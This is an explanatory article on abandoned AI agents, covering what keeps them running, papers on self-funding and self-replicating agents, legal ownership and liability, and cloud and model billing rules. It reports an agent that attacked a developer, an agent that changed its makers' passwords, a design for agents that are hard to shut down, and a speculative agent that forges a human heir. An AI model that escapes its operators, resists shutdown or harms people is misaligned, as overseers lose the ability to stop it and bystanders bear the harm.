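# Abandoned AI agents: how long they keep running after their operators are gone, and who notices

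## What an abandoned agent is and what it needs to keep running

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, without a person approving each step. It normally has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it, can change or stop it, and is responsible for what it does. An agent is abandoned when it can still act but no operator watches it, directs it or would respond to a message about it. If the operator dies, goes out of business or stops checking on it, the agent can keep running as long as its bills are paid and nothing it depends on breaks.

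In a hypothetical case, a man who restores old radios rents a small server for a few dollars a month and installs an agent on it. He gives it an email address and logins for two auction sites and a blog, and tells it to look for certain valves, write to sellers with questions and post a weekly note on prices. The server company and the company whose language model the agent uses both have his credit card on file. He dies one night in March, and his family doesn't know about the server. Half an hour after his death, the agent reads the new listings and writes to a seller in Ohio, who answers the next morning and gets a polite reply. On the first of April, both companies charge the card and the payments go through.

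People were discussing agents of this kind before many existed. *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, discussed "set-it-and-forget-it" agents started by someone who "might be long gone". Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, pointed out that a person could buy ten years of computing in advance, much as people reserve a domain name for ten years, and then walk away.

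The radio collector's agent is woken by a heartbeat, a scheduler that starts an agent at set intervals without a human request. A well-known example is in OpenClaw, a free, open-source framework that connects a language model to a user's messaging apps, files and accounts. In the version OpenClaw documented in April 2026, the heartbeat ran a full agent turn every 30 minutes (every hour with some Anthropic logins), day and night unless the user set active hours. Each time, the software prompted the model to read a checklist, if there was one, and to send back a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The software then discarded the acknowledgement. By default, the heartbeat ran without delivering anything to an outside channel. A user who heard nothing therefore couldn't tell from the silence whether the agent had stopped or was running normally with nothing to report.

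OpenClaw has since replaced its separate heartbeat feature with ordinary scheduled jobs, according to *Heartbeat migration* as it stood in November 2026. Setup creates one of these jobs, a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes and reports to the owner by direct message. According to a note for people upgrading, a missing delivery route no longer stops a run before it starts. The checks may therefore continue after the owner's chat account is lost.

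### Six needs, and who meets them

For the radio agent to do anything on a given day, six things have to be in place.

| Need | In the radio collector's case | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Host, the machine on which the agent's own program runs | A small rented server | A cloud company |
| Model access | Calls to a language model over the internet | The model provider |
| Money | A card on file with both companies | The dead man's bank |
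| Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) | Logins for email, auctions and the blog | The services that issued them |
| Trigger | The heartbeat | The agent's software, running on the host |
| Working software | The framework, its links to outside sites, the agent's stored memory | The framework's developers, the outside sites, and formerly the owner, who installed updates |

Nothing in the right-hand column requires the owner to act from day to day, though the agent still needs his money and once relied on his updates. Providers have rules about unpaid bills and dead account holders, but a company must learn of a death before it can act on it.

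How fast the money runs out depends on details the owner may never have thought about. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's running costs into model calls, outside tools, computing and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failures and retries. Model calls alone can vary widely in cost. According to OpenClaw's April documentation, a heartbeat that sent the whole conversation history used about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, while one that started a fresh session used 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 runs a day, that is 4.8 million tokens against 96,000 to 240,000, so a setting the owner chose before he died could make a prepaid balance last twenty to fifty times as long.

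Working software is the vaguest of the six needs, because an agent can keep running after it has stopped working well. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested this kind of decline over 400 simulated runs of 50 to 200 sessions each, with six models and ten memory systems. Accuracy tended to fall over the sessions. Summaries dropped details, similar memories crowded out the right one, and agents kept using outdated facts. In some systems, replacing the model that maintained the memory made the agent lose facts it had kept until then. Replies could stay well formed even after the memory had lost the value they were supposed to report.

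These results come from generated conversations with periodic quizzes, so they don't give a failure rate for a real agent on a real server. They do show the need to define when an agent has stopped running. An agent that has lost track of which valves its owner wanted but still writes to sellers is still running. It is sensible to measure whether the agent keeps sending messages, because that is what matters to the sellers.

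### How an operator disappears

Death is the clearest way for an agent to lose its operator, but probably not the most common. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) describe two others for agents that run on a blockchain and pay their expenses from a crypto wallet. An owner can lose the keys to the wallet, or the owner can be an online collective whose members drift away until no one votes. They note that no rule of the blockchain separates "a wallet whose owner is dead from one whose owner is asleep". The wallet keeps paying after monitoring and correction stop. The paper is speculative design, set in a fictional 2030s, and does not include a count of real cases. But the same problem applies to the radio collector's rented server, which needs no blockchain, because the cloud company still sees a valid card and a busy machine.

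Agents in organisations can also lose their operators. An employee builds an agent, connects it to the company's systems and takes a job elsewhere, while the company keeps paying a bill that nobody reads line by line. In other cases, the company dissolves and leaves behind a prepaid account and a few working keys.

People also lose interest. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh (2026) describes a real case, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun that posted an attack on him after he turned down code it had offered to a public software library. Its operator later came forward anonymously and said that the agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, created and managed its own scheduled reminders, and worked with minimal supervision, getting replies of five to ten words. The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut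 it down, and its account on the code-hosting site GitHub went quiet.

Nobody can verify the operator's story, and Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction. MJ Rathbun was not abandoned, since someone was reading its messages now and then and eventually responded. But if the operator had died on the first of those six days, outsiders would have seen much the same thing.

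### Abandoned, orphaned, dormant

An orphaned agent belongs to an organisation that still exists, but the employee responsible for it has left or changed jobs. The organisation owns the account and could assign someone else. The agent is abandoned only if no one there watches it or would respond to a complaint about it, and in a large company the two cases may be hard to tell apart. A dormant agent has not run for some stated period, say 90 days, but remains enabled and could run again. An agent can easily be both dormant and abandoned, because dormancy depends only on whether it has run, not on whether anyone is looking after it.

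"Operator" here means what Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. Ferreira distinguishes the owner from the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts, though they are often the same person. If a vendor runs an agent for a customer and the customer dies, the vendor can still switch it off. The agent no longer has a purpose, but it still has an operator, so it counts as abandoned only if the vendor is not paying attention either. Ferreira requires every kind of agent to have an identifiable owner who can effectively shut it down. Abandoned agents are those that fail this requirement in practice, even if someone's name is still on the account.

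An agent may still be able to act even when it is doing nothing. The radio agent acts every half hour, but if its owner had set it up to respond only to incoming email, it might sit idle for a year and then answer a stranger. Some designs also allow an agent to be revived after it stops. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a 2026 speculative design for agents that carry out a dead person's will, has the agent go dormant if the party running it disappears. Anyone who can prove possession of its memories may then revive it for a bounty. In the fiction of Hu and Fangting, an agent with an empty wallet freezes until somebody tops it up, perhaps decades later. It is more useful to measure an agent's lifespan from the operator's disappearance to the moment when the agent can no longer act unless somebody restores what it has lost, because such agents would hardly ever die if revival by a stranger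 counted as survival.

### The shortest time wins

Each of the six needs will fail at some point, and the agent stops at the first failure. It also stops if someone intervenes, for instance an heir who finds the server or a host that responds to a complaint. So the lifespan *T* is the shortest of all these times:

*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, *T* until someone intervenes)

Reliability engineers use the same reasoning for machines. The standard models assume that the parts fail independently and that the first failure makes the whole system fail, according to *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency.

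To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that each need fails at a constant rate λ, so that its chance of failing tomorrow doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. Its mean time to failure is then 1/λ, and its chance of surviving to time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). The agent survives only if every need does, so its chance of surviving to time *t* is the product of the needs' chances, e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)*t*). The agent therefore fails at a constant rate equal to the sum of the needs' rates, and its mean lifespan is one divided by that sum.

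In an invented example, an agent's host fails after 3 years on average, its payment card after 1 year and its software after 2 years. The failure rates are 1/3, 1 and 1/2 per year, which add up to 11/6. The agent's mean lifespan is therefore 6/11 of a year, or about 6.5 months, little more than half that of the card alone. Half of such agents would stop within about four and a half months, and about 16% would last longer than a year. The card would fail first in 55% of cases. A host that never failed would raise the mean lifespan only to 8 months, while a card that never failed would raise it to more than 14. If someone would also stop the agent after 2 years on average, the mean would drop from 6.5 months to about 5.

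Zittrain proposed that an agent halt after a certain number of steps until a human revives it. Internet data packets carry a similar limit on the number of hops they may make, so that a misrouted packet does not circulate forever. A step limit would stop an abandoned agent even if the card, the server and everything else kept working.

Adding the rates assumes that each need's risk of failing stays the same from day to day. But cards have expiry dates and providers announce retirement dates for models, so these risks aren't constant. If the three needs in the example failed at exactly 3 years, 1 year and 2 years, the agent would still stop at the first failure, but it would last 1 year instead of 6.5 months.

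An estimate of how long an agent will run is also too short if it ignores that one event can cause several failures. The radio collector's card pays for both the server and the model. Treating the two payments as separate risks, each with a mean time to failure of 1 year, would give a prediction of 6 months, but the mean is still 1 year because a single event ends both.

Repair is a bigger exception to the rule, because a repaired agent can keep running after its first failure. The models that NIST describes apply to systems that nobody repairs, and the handbook treats systems with spare parts separately. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between AI models from several providers. An agent that held the keys for all of them and could switch by itself would survive the loss of any one provider. Agents that could earn money to cover their own bills or copy themselves to new machines, which Qu and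 colleagues discuss, would be even less bound by the rule. Repair can also be accidental, as when a relative keeps an agent running by paying its dead operator's card bill without reading it.

### Why the evidence comes from other things

Nobody has measured these failure rates for abandoned agents, and no published study has counted such agents across the internet. In 2024 Zittrain complained that there was no inventory of where language models were embedded or who had set them up. Two years later there are better tools and some partial counts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a detector for agents that employees run on company machines without permission. The tests used synthetic agents, and the paper states that it cannot measure how common real ones are. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) comes closer to a count. It identifies 30,076 agents that ran on a schedule from a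 large collection of agents' posts and comments, excluding those that people operated by hand for a single session or abandoned after registering. The accounts abandoned at registration never got going, so they are not examples of agents that kept running without their owners. Posting activity alone does not show which of the 30,076 agents had operators who were still reading.

A bigger scan will not remove that difficulty, because an agent's traffic can look the same whether or not anyone is reading it. Better records for estimating how long unattended things last come from idle servers, old bots, lapsed domains and household devices whose makers have closed. Each shares some of an agent's needs. An idle server needs a host and someone to pay for it, a domain needs a renewal fee, and a bot needs credentials and an outside service that still accepts its requests. Most of them cannot read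 an error message and try something else, so their lifespans are a better guide to the radio collector's agent than to one that can repair itself.

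## Theoretical papers on agents that outlive their owners

The radio collector's agent depends on a dead man's credit card, and it stops once the bank cancels the card. Several theoretical papers consider an agent that earns money and pays its own bills. Qu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, call it a self-sovereign agent. They argue that it may keep running if its operator loses interest or disappears, because it can buy whatever it needs.

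Their definition has four parts. The agent works without real-time human oversight. It obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. It can survive the loss of any one machine, so no single party can easily shut it down. It changes its methods when its surroundings change.

According to the paper, no agent yet has all four properties, so it describes a path towards them in four levels. At Level 1, an agent can use tools, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computers and money. A Level 2 agent covers its costs from its own income but still runs on one host, which can switch it off however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can also copy itself to new machines. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code as markets and platform rules change.

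The collector's agent is at Level 1, where Qu and colleagues regard termination as trivial because someone only has to stop the process or revoke the credentials. The levels rank agents by how hard they are to stop, but the collector's agent keeps running because nobody tries to stop it. An agent with no sovereignty can outlast its owner by months, and its own income starts to matter when the owner's money runs out.

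### Breaking even

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue at least covers its costs:

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

Here *R* is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and *E*[*R*] is the revenue it can expect on average. The costs are the five kinds described earlier, from model calls to failed attempts, over the same period.

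Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee survival. An agent that only breaks even on average, with a surplus that varies randomly from week to week, will eventually run out of savings, however large they are. A positive average surplus gives the agent some chance of lasting indefinitely, and that chance depends heavily on its savings. By a standard approximation, an agent with savings *x*, an average weekly surplus *m* and a standard deviation *s* has a probability of about e^(−2*mx*/*s*²) of ever going broke. For example, if *m* is $10 and *s* is $50, an agent with $100 saved has a 45% chance of going broke, and one with $500 has less than 2%. Qu and colleagues mention that agents would hold reserves, but don't include reserves in their formula.

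They offer little evidence on income. They cite a LinkedIn post by a developer, Benavides, about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned around $200 in a week. They also cite a vendor's estimate that an agent using the MiniMax M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, running an agent for a week would cost about $168, which would leave the blogging agent about $32 for everything else. But the two figures describe different systems, so they don't show that any single agent broke even.

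Qu and colleagues concede most of this. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, in which Manus, a leading agent, succeeded at only 2.5% of jobs. That figure predates the current models. They know of no comprehensive benchmark that measures both what an agent earns and what it spends. Over long jobs, agents build on their own earlier mistakes, and when they modify themselves they can break things that used to work. Qu and colleagues don't expect larger models alone to remove these obstacles. Accumulated mistakes and faulty self-modifications are the most serious problems for an abandoned agent, because it has no operator to spot an error or undo a bad update.

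One reply to the objection that agents will never earn enough to keep running is that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow line of work, or some of the time. An agent that is only occasionally profitable would still have to pay server rent in bad months, so it would need savings or a host that charges nothing while the agent is idle.

The paper is more persuasive on why anyone would build such an agent. A developer whose agent can move between platforms loses less when one of them suspends an account, and the paper predicts that early designs will send part of the surplus back to the developer. If that developer died, the agent would keep sending money to a wallet that nobody checks.

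### Bankrupt agents and their heirs

Hu and Fangting imagine a self-funding agent that keeps its money on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain together. They write that such an agent can go bankrupt but can't die, and that anyone can revive it by adding money to its wallet. Their paper is a work of speculative design that uses invented documents from an imagined future to expose problems in that future. It draws on a real experiment, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, in which agents with their own wallets issued tokens to pay their costs.

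One paper calls an agent that has lost its owner "feralized", by analogy with domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild. Nobody is left to correct the agent, while its market keeps rewarding whatever brings in money, so its behavior eventually stops matching the goal its owner set. The paper gives the example of free-ranging cats, which kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States because they are good hunters. A feralized agent could likewise do harm without malfunctioning, by being good at its job.

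How far an agent would drift depends on whether it can change. The collector's agent has fixed instructions and no way to rewrite itself, so it is more likely to get worse at buying valves than to take up something new. Selection could still operate across many abandoned agents even if none of them changed, because those that happened to make money would keep running and the rest would stop. Years later, the survivors would be an unusually profitable group, whatever their owners had intended.

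The paper centres on ERC-42424, a fictional technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 20 February 2035. Its website copies the look of Ethereum's real registry of standards. The standard requires every agent to have a human owner, who can name an heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody claims it, a community of verified humans votes on a new owner, and if too few people vote, the agent passes to a collectively governed commons.

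Hu and Fangting then tried to break their own rules by playing both designers and attackers in dialogue with language models. The game has six stages and opens with an ordinary agent whose owner is whoever holds the private key. The owner dies and the agent carries on as before, so the designers respond with the inheritance standard. Attackers then forge a death certificate to take a living person's agents, or suppress a real one so that they can keep collecting a dead owner's profits. A contract that hands over valuable property when a particular person dies also gives somebody a reason to kill that person.

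In the fifth stage the designers add independent witnesses, delays, and a way for people to prove they are still alive. These measures bring back the notaries and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. They also make a verified human identity more valuable, and so more worth faking. In the last stage an agent creates a fake human with identity papers and names it as heir, so that the agent inherits itself when the real owner dies.

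The designers could answer with a stricter identity check, but that would only invite a better forgery, so the game never settles. Hu and Fangting treat this as their central finding, but it is weaker than it sounds. Banks and probate courts also use identity checks that people sometimes defeat, and those checks remain useful because fraud is costly and fairly rare. A game played in conversation can't measure how much an attack would cost. Hu and Fangting also list a simpler difficulty among their open problems: nobody has to adopt the standard. An owner who never considered what would happen to an agent is unlikely to have registered an heir for it.

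### How much of an agent is on the blockchain

The claim that such agents never die assumes that the blockchain holds everything they need. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* acknowledges that even the blockchain lasts only while people maintain it. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes a program meant to exist for its own sake, not as a tool for humans. The researchers deployed it in 2022 on Rinkeby, an Ethereum test network that Ethereum's developers have since retired.

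The parts of an agent are usually in different places. A well-documented example is tee_hee_he, an agent that posted on the social network X. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates it to 29 October 2024. Its makers wanted to prove that no human was secretly writing its posts, so they put it in a trusted execution environment, hardware that prevents even the machine's administrator from reading or altering a program while it runs. The software inside changed the passwords for the agent's email and X accounts, and for a time its makers couldn't log in. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes where each part of the agent was.

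| Part of the agent | Where it was | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | Ethereum | Loss of the private key, which was held in the secure machine |
| Main program, memory and passwords | One secure machine | The makers or the host switching it off |
| Language model | Outside companies, reached through the service OpenRouter | A closed account, an unpaid bill or a withdrawn model |
| Public voice | An account on X | Suspension by X |
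| Account recovery | An outside email host | The email host closing |

Only the wallet was on a blockchain. If the machine had failed and the key had been lost, the balance would still be on Ethereum, but nobody could spend it. Nous Research doesn't describe any way for the wallet to pay for the machine or the model. The software released the account passwords to the makers after seven days, and they could shut the agent down at any time. The secure hardware was meant to stop people from interfering with the agent, but it did nothing to keep the agent running.

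*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) went further than most toward moving an agent's computation onto the blockchain as well. Its agent used a neural network with 416 adjustable numbers, or weights, compared with billions in large language models. Even with a network that small, an ordinary computer did the calculations, and the blockchain only checked proofs that they came from the right network. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a blockchain test network, and the host computer had to resume it twice. Suzuki states that whoever runs that computer can halt or seize the agent.

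Defenders of permanence can reasonably reply that an agent needn't depend on any one company if it can buy from whoever is selling. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* names Venice.ai, which sells access to language models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. An agent that could switch between such sellers would survive the failure of any one of them. It would still always need at least one seller of computing, one seller of model access, and software that both continued to support. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of work on AI agents and blockchains, lists agents that fund themselves from blockchain income among the sparsest areas of the field.

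The same limits apply to reviving a frozen agent. A stranger who tops up its wallet after thirty years supplies only money, and the machine, model and websites it used may all be gone. Strangers do take an interest in such agents, though not always in a way that funds them. According to Phala, someone unconnected with the makers of tee_hee_he issued a cryptocurrency token in its name within 34 minutes of their announcing the agent.

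### Who owns an ownerless agent

Under current American law an AI system is property. It has no rights or duties and can't itself be liable, as *Operational Agency* (2026) sets out. The legal question about an abandoned agent is therefore who owns it.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) applies two old doctrines to the ownership of AI agents. If an agent can be traced to its creator, Fagan would apply accession, the rule that the owner of a cow also owns its calf. The creator would then own the agent, whatever it produces, and any agents it makes. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that agents created by other agents, without human instruction, belong to nobody. Fagan replies that people invest less in things they can't keep, and that unowned agents would undercut taxed competitors. On this reasoning, the radio collector's agent belongs to his estate because his name is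 on the accounts.

Who owns an agent that nobody can trace depends on where it runs. If it is on a company's private server, the company owns it. If it is on a rented cloud server, Fagan prefers first possession, the rule for wild animals, under which the first person to gain control becomes the owner. Decrypting the code and getting access to it would count as control. The cloud company gets no special claim, because it doesn't control the code and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. If an agent isn't worth capturing, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

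This has practical problems. Breaking into somebody's cloud account is a crime in the United States, and Fagan accepts that the law would have to change to permit captures. The finder of an agent like the collector's would also gain access to a dead man's email and his correspondence with sellers, so the comparison with a wild animal fits poorly. And the finder has to know that the agent has no owner. Fagan compares a banknote on a restaurant floor, which a finder can usually keep, with a wallet that someone left behind and may come back for. An agent whose owner is in hospital for two months looks the same from outside as one whose owner has died.

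Corporations need human directors, but limited liability companies (LLCs) have looser rules. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could form an LLC, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. This can also happen unintentionally, for instance when a sole member dies. The uniform act that many American states use as a model dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days, or another period set in the operating agreement.

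Fagan notes that the uniform act lists some grounds for dissolution that an operating agreement can't waive, and that having no members is not on the list. This suggests a founder could use the agreement to waive the 90-day limit. Fagan is still unsure whether such a company could lawfully continue past the limit, and thinks existing law probably prohibits companies with no human managers. An LLC containing an abandoned agent would probably dissolve within months, but that would not stop the program.

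### Who would pay for the harm

If an agent cheats a seller two years after its owner's death, the seller needs somebody to sue. Fagan suggests that the law could hold the creator strictly liable (liable without proof of fault), even for acts the creator couldn't have foreseen. Krook (2026) discusses criminal law in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* and would hold users, developers, and the workers whom agents hire online responsible, but rejects punishing the AI itself. If the user is dead, that leaves the developers and any hired workers. For an agent that acts on nobody's behalf, Ferreira places responsibility on the current owner, so an heir could inherit that responsibility along with the agent.

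*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) would let claimants proceed against the agent itself. It considers an AI that pays for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. The paper compares this AI to a ship whose owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software if the law gave the agent limited personhood for that purpose, which would not require deciding whether it was conscious.

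Fagan objects that personhood doesn't make an agent easier to find, since it could hide its earnings behind other agents that nobody can trace. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) finds a similar split in the wider literature, between authors who favour limited personhood and those who would hold the developer accountable. Qu and colleagues would combine the two. An agent could be a defendant and carry insurance, but people who enabled or profited from it would stay liable so that they couldn't use it to avoid responsibility.

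The ship comparison works only if there is something to seize. A port can hold a ship, but no one can open a crypto wallet without its key. Hu and Fangting suggest acting on the businesses around the agent instead, for example by having the issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to an ordinary currency) freeze the agent's holdings. That wouldn't work for ether, which has no issuer. The collector's agent owns nothing, so the only targets are his estate and the companies that serve the agent.

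All these remedies begin after somebody has suffered harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the legal status of agents that outlive their principals to lawmakers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes cutting such agents off earlier, through a register that would refuse any agent without a clear owner. An agent detached from the person it acts for would lose its authority when its credential expired or it failed to check in, and participating services would then turn it away. Unlike a lawsuit or a death registry, an expiry date works even if nobody has noticed that the owner is gone, but only with services that check it.

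### From possible to common

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies and governments could prevent self-sovereign agents. They answer that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". That is a fair defence of their thesis, but how many abandoned agents are running, and for how long, is a question about prevalence.

In theory, five conditions would together be enough to keep an abandoned agent running for a long time: its income exceeds its costs, it has savings for bad stretches, somebody will sell it computing and model access without asking for a person's identity, its software can switch between sellers, and nobody intervenes. If each condition held for half of all agents, independently of the others, about 3% would meet all five. If the same half met every condition, 50% would. The papers contain no data to show which figure is closer, or to support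 the assumption of one half.

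## What providers' terms say about unpaid bills, inactive accounts and dead account holders

An abandoned agent can run for several months without an income if its host and model provider keep serving a customer who has stopped answering. Those companies' billing pages and contracts set out when they will stop service. The rules are strict when the card on the account fails, but they rarely affect an agent whose card still works, because a company that is paid on time has little reason to check whether the customer is alive.

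### From a failed payment to a stopped server

DigitalOcean rents out small servers like the radio collector's. According to its help page *Late Payments*, edited in May 2026, the company charges the customer's card on the first of each month for the previous month's use. If the card fails, it tries any other payment method on file, and if none works, the account becomes past due. DigitalOcean then emails the owner and blocks the account from creating new servers, but existing servers keep running. If the debt remains, DigitalOcean suspends the account, powers the servers down and may later delete them.

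An agent can therefore keep running throughout the past-due stage while reminders go unread in its dead operator's inbox. DigitalOcean doesn't publish how long that stage lasts, and the timing varies by account. In March 2026 it still listed 14 days for the suspension stage, but it had removed that figure by May.

Some smaller companies do give specific time periods. The web host Liquid Web suspends an account if it receives no payment within 14 days of the past-due notice, according to its *Past Due Invoice*. At the storage company Wasabi, services "usually remain active" for the first 30 days, and the risk of suspension begins on day 31, according to its *Pay-Go*.

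Under its customer agreement of June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, may suspend some or all of a non-paying customer's services as soon as it gives notice. If the bill is still unpaid 30 days after the suspension, AWS closes the account. The closure becomes permanent after 60 days according to AWS's support page, or 90 according to its account documentation. The difference matters little when a bill is unpaid, because both pages require the customer to pay what is owed within 30 days of closure. A relative would therefore have about 60 days from the suspension to save the account.

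According to Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*, Google "might stop running your services" when a bank declines a payment. If Google suspends the billing account, it also suspends everything attached to that account, and some resources may be permanently lost after a "protracted period".

An Azure customer with an overdue bill first sees a warning while the subscription is still active, according to Microsoft, which runs the cloud service. Microsoft then disables the subscription. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* says that virtual machines then shut down, storage becomes read-only, and permanent deletion follows 1 to 90 days later, depending on the type of subscription. Microsoft's *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription* puts that period at 90 days for ordinary pay-as-you-go customers.

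| Host | How long the agent keeps running after the card fails | What stops it | When the data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Until AWS gives notice of suspension | Suspension | 60 or 90 days after closure, which comes 30 days after suspension |
| Google Cloud | Until Google stops the services | A declined payment or a suspended billing account | After a "protracted period" |
| Azure | While the subscription is active but overdue | Microsoft disabling the subscription | Usually 90 days later |
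| DigitalOcean | Throughout the past-due stage | Suspension, when the server powers down | At some unpublished time after suspension |

The middle columns list the terms that determine how long an agent keeps running, and they contain almost no numbers. The companies specify how long they will keep a debtor's files but are vague about when they will switch off the machine. They also mostly describe what they may do, so the documents don't show what usually happens.

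A few customers have described losing data or service after missing payments. In *My VM was deleted by system due to delay payment about 30days*, posted on a Google forum, elec2rak reported losing almost ten years of data because of a late payment. On a Microsoft forum, shah (2026) wrote that a company had missed its Azure payments because an employee had left, and that the apps it wanted back were still down after it had paid. People whose services kept running through months of unpaid bills would have had no reason to post, so these complaints can't show how often hosts are lenient.

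The effect of a late payment also differs by host. On AWS, services restart within minutes if the customer clears the debt by credit card. Most Azure resources resume automatically, though this can take a day. DigitalOcean leaves the servers off until someone turns them on again. A widow who pays her husband's bills without asking what they are for could therefore restart an agent on AWS or Azure, if its software starts with the machine, but not on DigitalOcean.

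### Prepaid credit for the model

Model providers give a shorter grace period, because most of their smaller customers pay in advance. Under OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, new customers buy credit before using the API (the interface through which programs call a model). The minimum purchase is $5 and the suggested one is $10. Calls begin to fail shortly after the credit runs out, and the balance can go negative during the delay. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes much the same system.

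Credit at both companies expires a year after purchase. OpenAI has shortened this to 180 days for credit bought in Japan after 13 November 2026. So nobody can buy ten years of model calls from either company in advance, as Zittrain imagined someone doing with computing. Google's prepaid credit for its Gemini models also lasts one year.

Credit expiry is much less likely to stop an agent if the account reloads automatically. When the balance falls below a chosen threshold, automatic reload charges the card and adds credit with a new expiry date. OpenAI turns this on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, but an Anthropic customer has to switch it on. If an operator dies having kept the default settings, an agent using Anthropic stops when it has spent the account's balance, while one using OpenAI keeps running until the card stops working.

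Practice has differed from the written rule here too. In *OpenAI API billing*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complained that the company had begun enforcing the one-year limit on older paid credit without warning. If that is right, some credit had remained usable after its expiry date.

Spending limits stop an agent only temporarily. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a notification and let traffic continue, from hard limits, which can block it until the next monthly cycle. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500 for the lowest standard tier, $1,000 for the next and $200,000 for the one above. An organisation that reaches its cap can't use the API again until midnight UTC on the first of the next month, unless it asks for a higher limit. An abandoned agent that hit the cap on the 20th would stop for about ten days,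 and a seller who had been getting its emails might reasonably think somebody had switched it off. The agent would then start again if its heartbeat was still running.

Cancelling billing may not stop an agent immediately. If an heir cancels prepaid billing at OpenAI, automatic reload ends, but the account can still use its remaining credit.

### How a card outlives its holder

A person's death doesn't affect their card until somebody tells the bank. The news usually comes from the family, an executor or an official notice, and it can take weeks, or much longer if the person lived alone. Meanwhile, every company with the card on file can charge it. If nobody pays the card bill, the issuer will block the card after some missed payments. But many people pay that bill by direct debit from a current account, in which case the payments continue out of the dead person's money.

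Subscriptions also renew automatically. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumer products such as ChatGPT, let the company charge the customer at each renewal "until you cancel". Anthropic's consumer terms do the same.

Card networks have spent years making sure that payments don't stop when a card expires. When a bank that participates in Visa Account Updater reissues a card, it submits the new number and expiry date to Visa. A few days before billing a customer, a participating merchant sends in the card details it has stored and receives any changes, according to a fact sheet from Visa. GoDaddy's *About credit card Account Updater programs* describes how the company, which sells domain names and hosting, automatically updates a customer's payment details and then tries to take the payment. This can happen even if the customer has died and nobody is there to receive the new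 card.

Cardholders can decline the service, but a customer who has died can no longer do so. KeyPoint, a Californian credit union, requires a separate opt-out for each card number, according to its *Visa Account Updater*. Banks can also block particular merchants from receiving updates, but they don't always block the right ones. American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers* reports complaints from people whose unwanted charges continued on a new card.

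The updating service can also make an agent stop sooner, because Visa uses it to report closed accounts as well as new card numbers. A merchant that checks the service before billing will learn that the bank has closed the card. Some merchants don't take part and will find out only when the next charge fails. AWS, like DigitalOcean, may then charge any other valid payment method on the account, so an old debit card could keep the server running.

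AWS may suspend a customer that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course" or has gone into liquidation, even if it has paid every bill, but AWS has to find out first. A liquidator who closes the company's bank account will stop the payments within a billing cycle or so. If the founders of a two-person start-up abandon it without dissolving it, the company's card keeps working until the bank account is empty.

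None of these billing rules will stop the agent as long as its bills are paid. AWS can end any customer's contract with 30 days' notice, and a model provider can retire the model, but neither would happen because the owner had died.

### What counts as an active account

Several companies have rules for removing unused accounts. Most of these rules wouldn't apply to an abandoned agent that is still running, because they are based on account use and the agent uses its account all day.

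Microsoft treats an Azure subscription as unused after more than 12 months without usage, activity or an open support request. It then warns the customer, blocks the subscription 30 days later and deletes it 90 days after that, so an idle subscription lasts about 16 months. A subscription with a running server never enters this process, even if its owner is dead. In its documentation for Azure in China, Microsoft lists "generating metered usage" among the activities that keep a billing account open, so usage alone is enough.

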